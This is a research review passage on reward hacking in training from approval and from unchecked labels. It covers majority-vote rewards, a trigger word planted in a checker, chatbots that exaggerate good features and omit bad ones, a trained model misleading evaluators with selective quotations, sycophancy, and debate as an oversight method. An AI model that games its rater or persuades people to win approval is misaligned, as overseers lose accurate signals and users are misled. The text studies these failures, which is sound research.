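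The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks, which cover mathematics, programming and general tasks.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored correct answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Most common answer, unchecked | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof check, with a penalty if it fails | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Proof check, with the most common answer rewarded if it fails | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

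With the penalty, the proof check did about as well as stored answers, even though roughly 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, largely because of faults in the steps before the proof. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last row to the reward reinforcing a false consensus. But the rule in that row rewards the most common answer whether or not the proof succeeds, so under the published formula it is the same as no check. If so, the gaps of up to 7 points between the last row and the row with no check come from variation between runs or from details of the implementation. The proof check's benefit over plain voting appeared in all three models but was less than 3 points, so it needs replication.

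In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtained correct answers for only 20% of the problems. They wanted to use those labels where a correction would change training most, which they measured by comparing how strongly training would reinforce or discourage each answer under the true label and under the majority's.

If five of eight answers agree on a wrong result, two are right and one is wrong in some other way, the formula for Group Relative Policy Optimization gives a distance of about 5.3 between the pushes from the majority label and those from the true label. If none of the eight is right, the distance is 2.8, because the true label removes a misleading push but there is no right answer to reinforce. If the majority is right, the distance is zero, so obtaining the true label changes nothing.

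Calculating this distance requires the label, so small classifiers were trained to predict it from the model's answers and internal activity. The scores below are averages across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Problems with correct labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |
| None | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| A random 20% | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
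| The 20% with the largest true distance | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
| 20% chosen by the classifiers, with doubtful problems discarded | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |

Labelling randomly chosen problems did not help here, while the full method did almost as well as labelling every problem. But the full method, unlike the others, also discarded problems whose majority answer looked unreliable. Better targeting without discarding, shown in the row for the largest true distance, gained about 4 points over random choice on the largest model and nothing on the smallest. Random choice also worked better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the labelled problems. Much of the full method's benefit therefore came from not rewarding doubtful answers, as in *JURY-RL*, and not only from choosing the right ones to check.

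Even a poor check can help if it influences the result without deciding it. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model writes a short program to check an answer's calculations, and answers that pass get extra votes. Only 25–39% of the answers this check approved were right, according to Gupta and Joshi, yet voting with the extra votes beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the check as a strict filter hurt results.

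These results only partly apply to human raters. In mathematics, the developer can use one correct label to score all eight answers to a problem and reuse it at every later step. Eight essays on a legal problem have no common final answer to compare, so a specialist would have to read each one, as well as the new ones the model writes later. Checking 20% of legal problems could therefore take far more work than checking the same share in mathematics.

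Persuasion is also harder to correct. A wrong majority comes from mistakes the model already makes, but a model can learn to trigger a rater's mistakes often, because training reinforces whatever triggers them. The earlier experiment with a trigger word planted in a checker is a closer comparison. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing the faulty checker with a trusted one at every tenth step reduced milder damage to a delay, but preventing collapse took a trusted check at every second step. Even then, the model kept using the trigger. A few specialist labels might therefore slow the growth of persuasion without stopping it, and 20% may not be enough.

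### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers can be checked if the auditor waits. The auditor records who approved what, decides in advance which outcome to measure and when, and later compares the approvals with the outcomes.

Forecasts are the simplest case, though a single forecast proves little. Events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should still fail to happen 30% of the time, so the auditor needs many forecasts and a score such as the squared error. If an event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast has an error of 0.81 and a 60% forecast has an error of 0.36. If training raises raters' approval while the average error stays the same or grows, the model has learned to make its forecasts more convincing but not more accurate.

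The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues compared customers' ratings of chatbot advice before and after they learned what they had bought. Ratings of one chatbot fell sharply. The delay was artificially short because the researchers revealed the result in the same session.

Real outcomes take longer to measure, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time they are known. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that did or did not seek a relationship with them. Over a month, the relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood during conversations by 2.53 percentage points more, but that benefit shrank with repetition and did not lead to better psychological or social health. Momentary mood is not the same as approval, but a developer who rewarded it would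 have favoured a chatbot with no lasting benefit.

Liang and colleagues avoid the delay by simulating the outcome. An immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the model can inflate that expectation. If the rater instead sees an outcome from a simulator without access to the conversation, the model gains nothing by inflating it. Their theory holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, because its mistakes do not depend on what the model tells the customer. Their simulation was easy, though, since the main question was whether a television had a listed feature. Simulating the results of a divorce or a career change would require knowledge that may not exist.

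Another shortcut is to have experts predict the effects of advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked expert raters to imagine someone following each piece of advice for several months and to rank its likely impact. Their rankings may be better informed than the user's first reaction, but the experts are still judging the text, and a persuasive text could mislead them too.

Confounding is a more serious problem than delay, because waiting longer does not solve it. People who approve of advice are more likely to follow it, and those who follow it may differ from those who don't. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week study of chatbot use in which the assigned type of chatbot had no significant effect on outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.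 To attribute an outcome to the advice, the auditor has to assign people to different models at random and include those who ignored the advice.

Regret is an incomplete substitute for a measured outcome because it misses some of the worst cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, people had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude endorsed. Some ended relationships or lost money, but most still held the belief and expressed no regret, so an auditor who counted only regret would have recorded the cases where persuasion was most complete as successes.

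Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations where Claude risked distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. This fits the idea that approval can reward such behaviour. But the cases of regret came from a separate set of conversations, so the study does not show whether the same people approved at first and regretted it later. It could also detect regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

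Regret can depend on more than the quality of the advice. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), people doing data analysis reported more regret about using guidance attributed to an AI (median 5.0) than guidance attributed to an expert or a group of analysts (2.0). Regret was also lower among people who said the guidance had made them more confident. A model that learned to increase users' confidence might therefore reduce regret without improving their results.

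### Smaller questions for the rater

A rater who can't assess a long answer in three minutes may still be able to check one sentence of it. If medical advice is split into claims, for example, raters can check whether a drug interacts with alcohol or whether a cited trial exists, instead of deciding whether the advice is good. They can look up the easier claims and pass the rest to specialists. A confident tone then has less effect, since nobody is judging the answer as a whole.

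The closest evidence from training concerns AI judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a judge that worked through a checklist trained better models than specialised reward models did, although the judge was less accurate on a standard test of judges. This support is indirect because a checklist lists what an answer should do, not the claims it makes.

If the auditor scores an answer by the percentage of its claims that are true, the model can raise the score by adding obvious truths. An answer with six claims, two of them false, scores 67%. Six more true claims would raise that to 83% without removing either error. A better score would count the false claims that could affect the reader's decision, but somebody would have to judge which ones those are.

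Claim-by-claim checking can also miss what an answer leaves out. Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate feedback produced chatbots that invented or exaggerated good features and omitted or played down bad ones. Checking each statement would catch the inventions but not the omissions. It would also miss a genuine quotation that does not support the conclusion, which was one way Wen and colleagues' trained model misled its evaluators. The rater still has to decide whether the claims are complete and whether the conclusion follows from them.

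Debate between models shifts the work of finding these faults from the rater to an opposing model. Two models defend opposing answers and can attack each other's arguments, and a rater picks the winner. If the question is about a long passage, one model might quote a sentence to support its answer, and the other might quote the next sentence, which reverses the meaning. The rater then compares two sentences instead of searching 5,000 tokens. Debate can also expose omissions, because pointing them out helps the opponent win.

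The rater's approval still determines who wins, so a debater can earn reward by being persuasive. Debate helps if it is easier to expose a false argument than to make one convincing, and that may depend on the subject and the rater. In the debate study that Wen and colleagues cited in their defence, judges had a tool that marked genuine quotations, so they did not have to rely on argument alone.

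Debaters may also share a mistake. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) shows that checking between models does not remove errors in their shared blind spot. If 20% of claims are wrong and a quarter of those errors are in the shared blind spot, 5% of claims remain wrong however carefully the models check each other. The paper also notes that a model that revises its answers without outside feedback can make them worse.

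Both methods therefore need testing against known answers before a developer relies on them. An auditor could give raters the same specialist-reviewed questions in three formats, with the full answer alone, with separate claims, or with a debate, and compare the false positive rates. The auditor should repeat the test after training, because a debater that has learned which arguments win may mislead raters who resisted it before.

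### Influence without an agreed error

None of these methods supplies a right answer where people don't agree that one exists. An auditor can still measure a chatbot's influence, because that only requires comparing people who use it with people who don't. Suppose support for a tax rises from 50% to 58% among people who discuss it with a chatbot, and from 50% to 51% in a control group that does not. If the auditor assigned people to the groups at random, the chatbot raised support by about 7 points, allowing for chance variation. The experiment can't show whether people's opinions became better or worse.

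Approval is a poor guide even to whether advice influences people. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to a human adviser, or getting no advice. People rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the three groups. In such a setting, a model could win raters' approval without changing what they do.

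An AI can also influence something other than the opinion under discussion. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or were in a group with no AI. People generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one. Feeling understood explained more of this difference than feeling more certain did.

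The timing of the measurement matters too. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI the next time. The researchers asked for that choice immediately, so the effect could have been temporary. They ran a month-long study to test whether it was.

Any such influence can be a reward exploit only if R* can differ from approval. One view is that R* can't differ. If the designer of a story-writing model wants stories that readers like, then readers' approval is both the intended reward and the training reward, so there is no gap to exploit. On this view, someone who dislikes the resulting stories just has different taste, and calling the stories an exploit presents that disagreement as a measurement.

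The opposing view is that people's own judgement sets the standard, so R* is the approval they would give if they knew the relevant facts, had time to think and were free of pressure. Sharma and colleagues take a similar approach by judging an AI's influence against the user's own values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could make the person believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above conservation, or write a public comment that does not express their position. Anyone can check the belief about the forest against the facts, and the person can check the comment by reading it. Only the ranking requires a judgement about which values are really the person's own.

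An auditor could approximate reflective judgement by asking a random group of raters to reconsider their verdicts a week later, after reading the best case against those verdicts and learning of any false claims in the output. A control group would reconsider without this information, because opinions also change with time. If the information reduced approval of the trained model's outputs much more than approval of outputs from the model before training, the auditor would have evidence that training had exploited hasty or uninformed judgement.

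This is still not independent ground truth in the sense used so far. It comes from raters, the model's influence on them may last longer than a week, and whoever selects the opposing case can influence the result. People may also discover what they want only while reflecting. *The Verification Horizon* similarly argues that, for coding agents, human intent is underspecified by nature and every check is a proxy for it.

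The first view is right that a change of opinion is not by itself evidence of an exploit. But that view applies only when the designer wants immediate approval for its own sake, and few designers do. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though users in its trial had liked it, so the company evidently wanted more than their approval. A designer who wants something more should write down what it is before measuring the model's influence. Otherwise, they can too easily call a shift in opinion persuasion or good advice depending on whether they like it.
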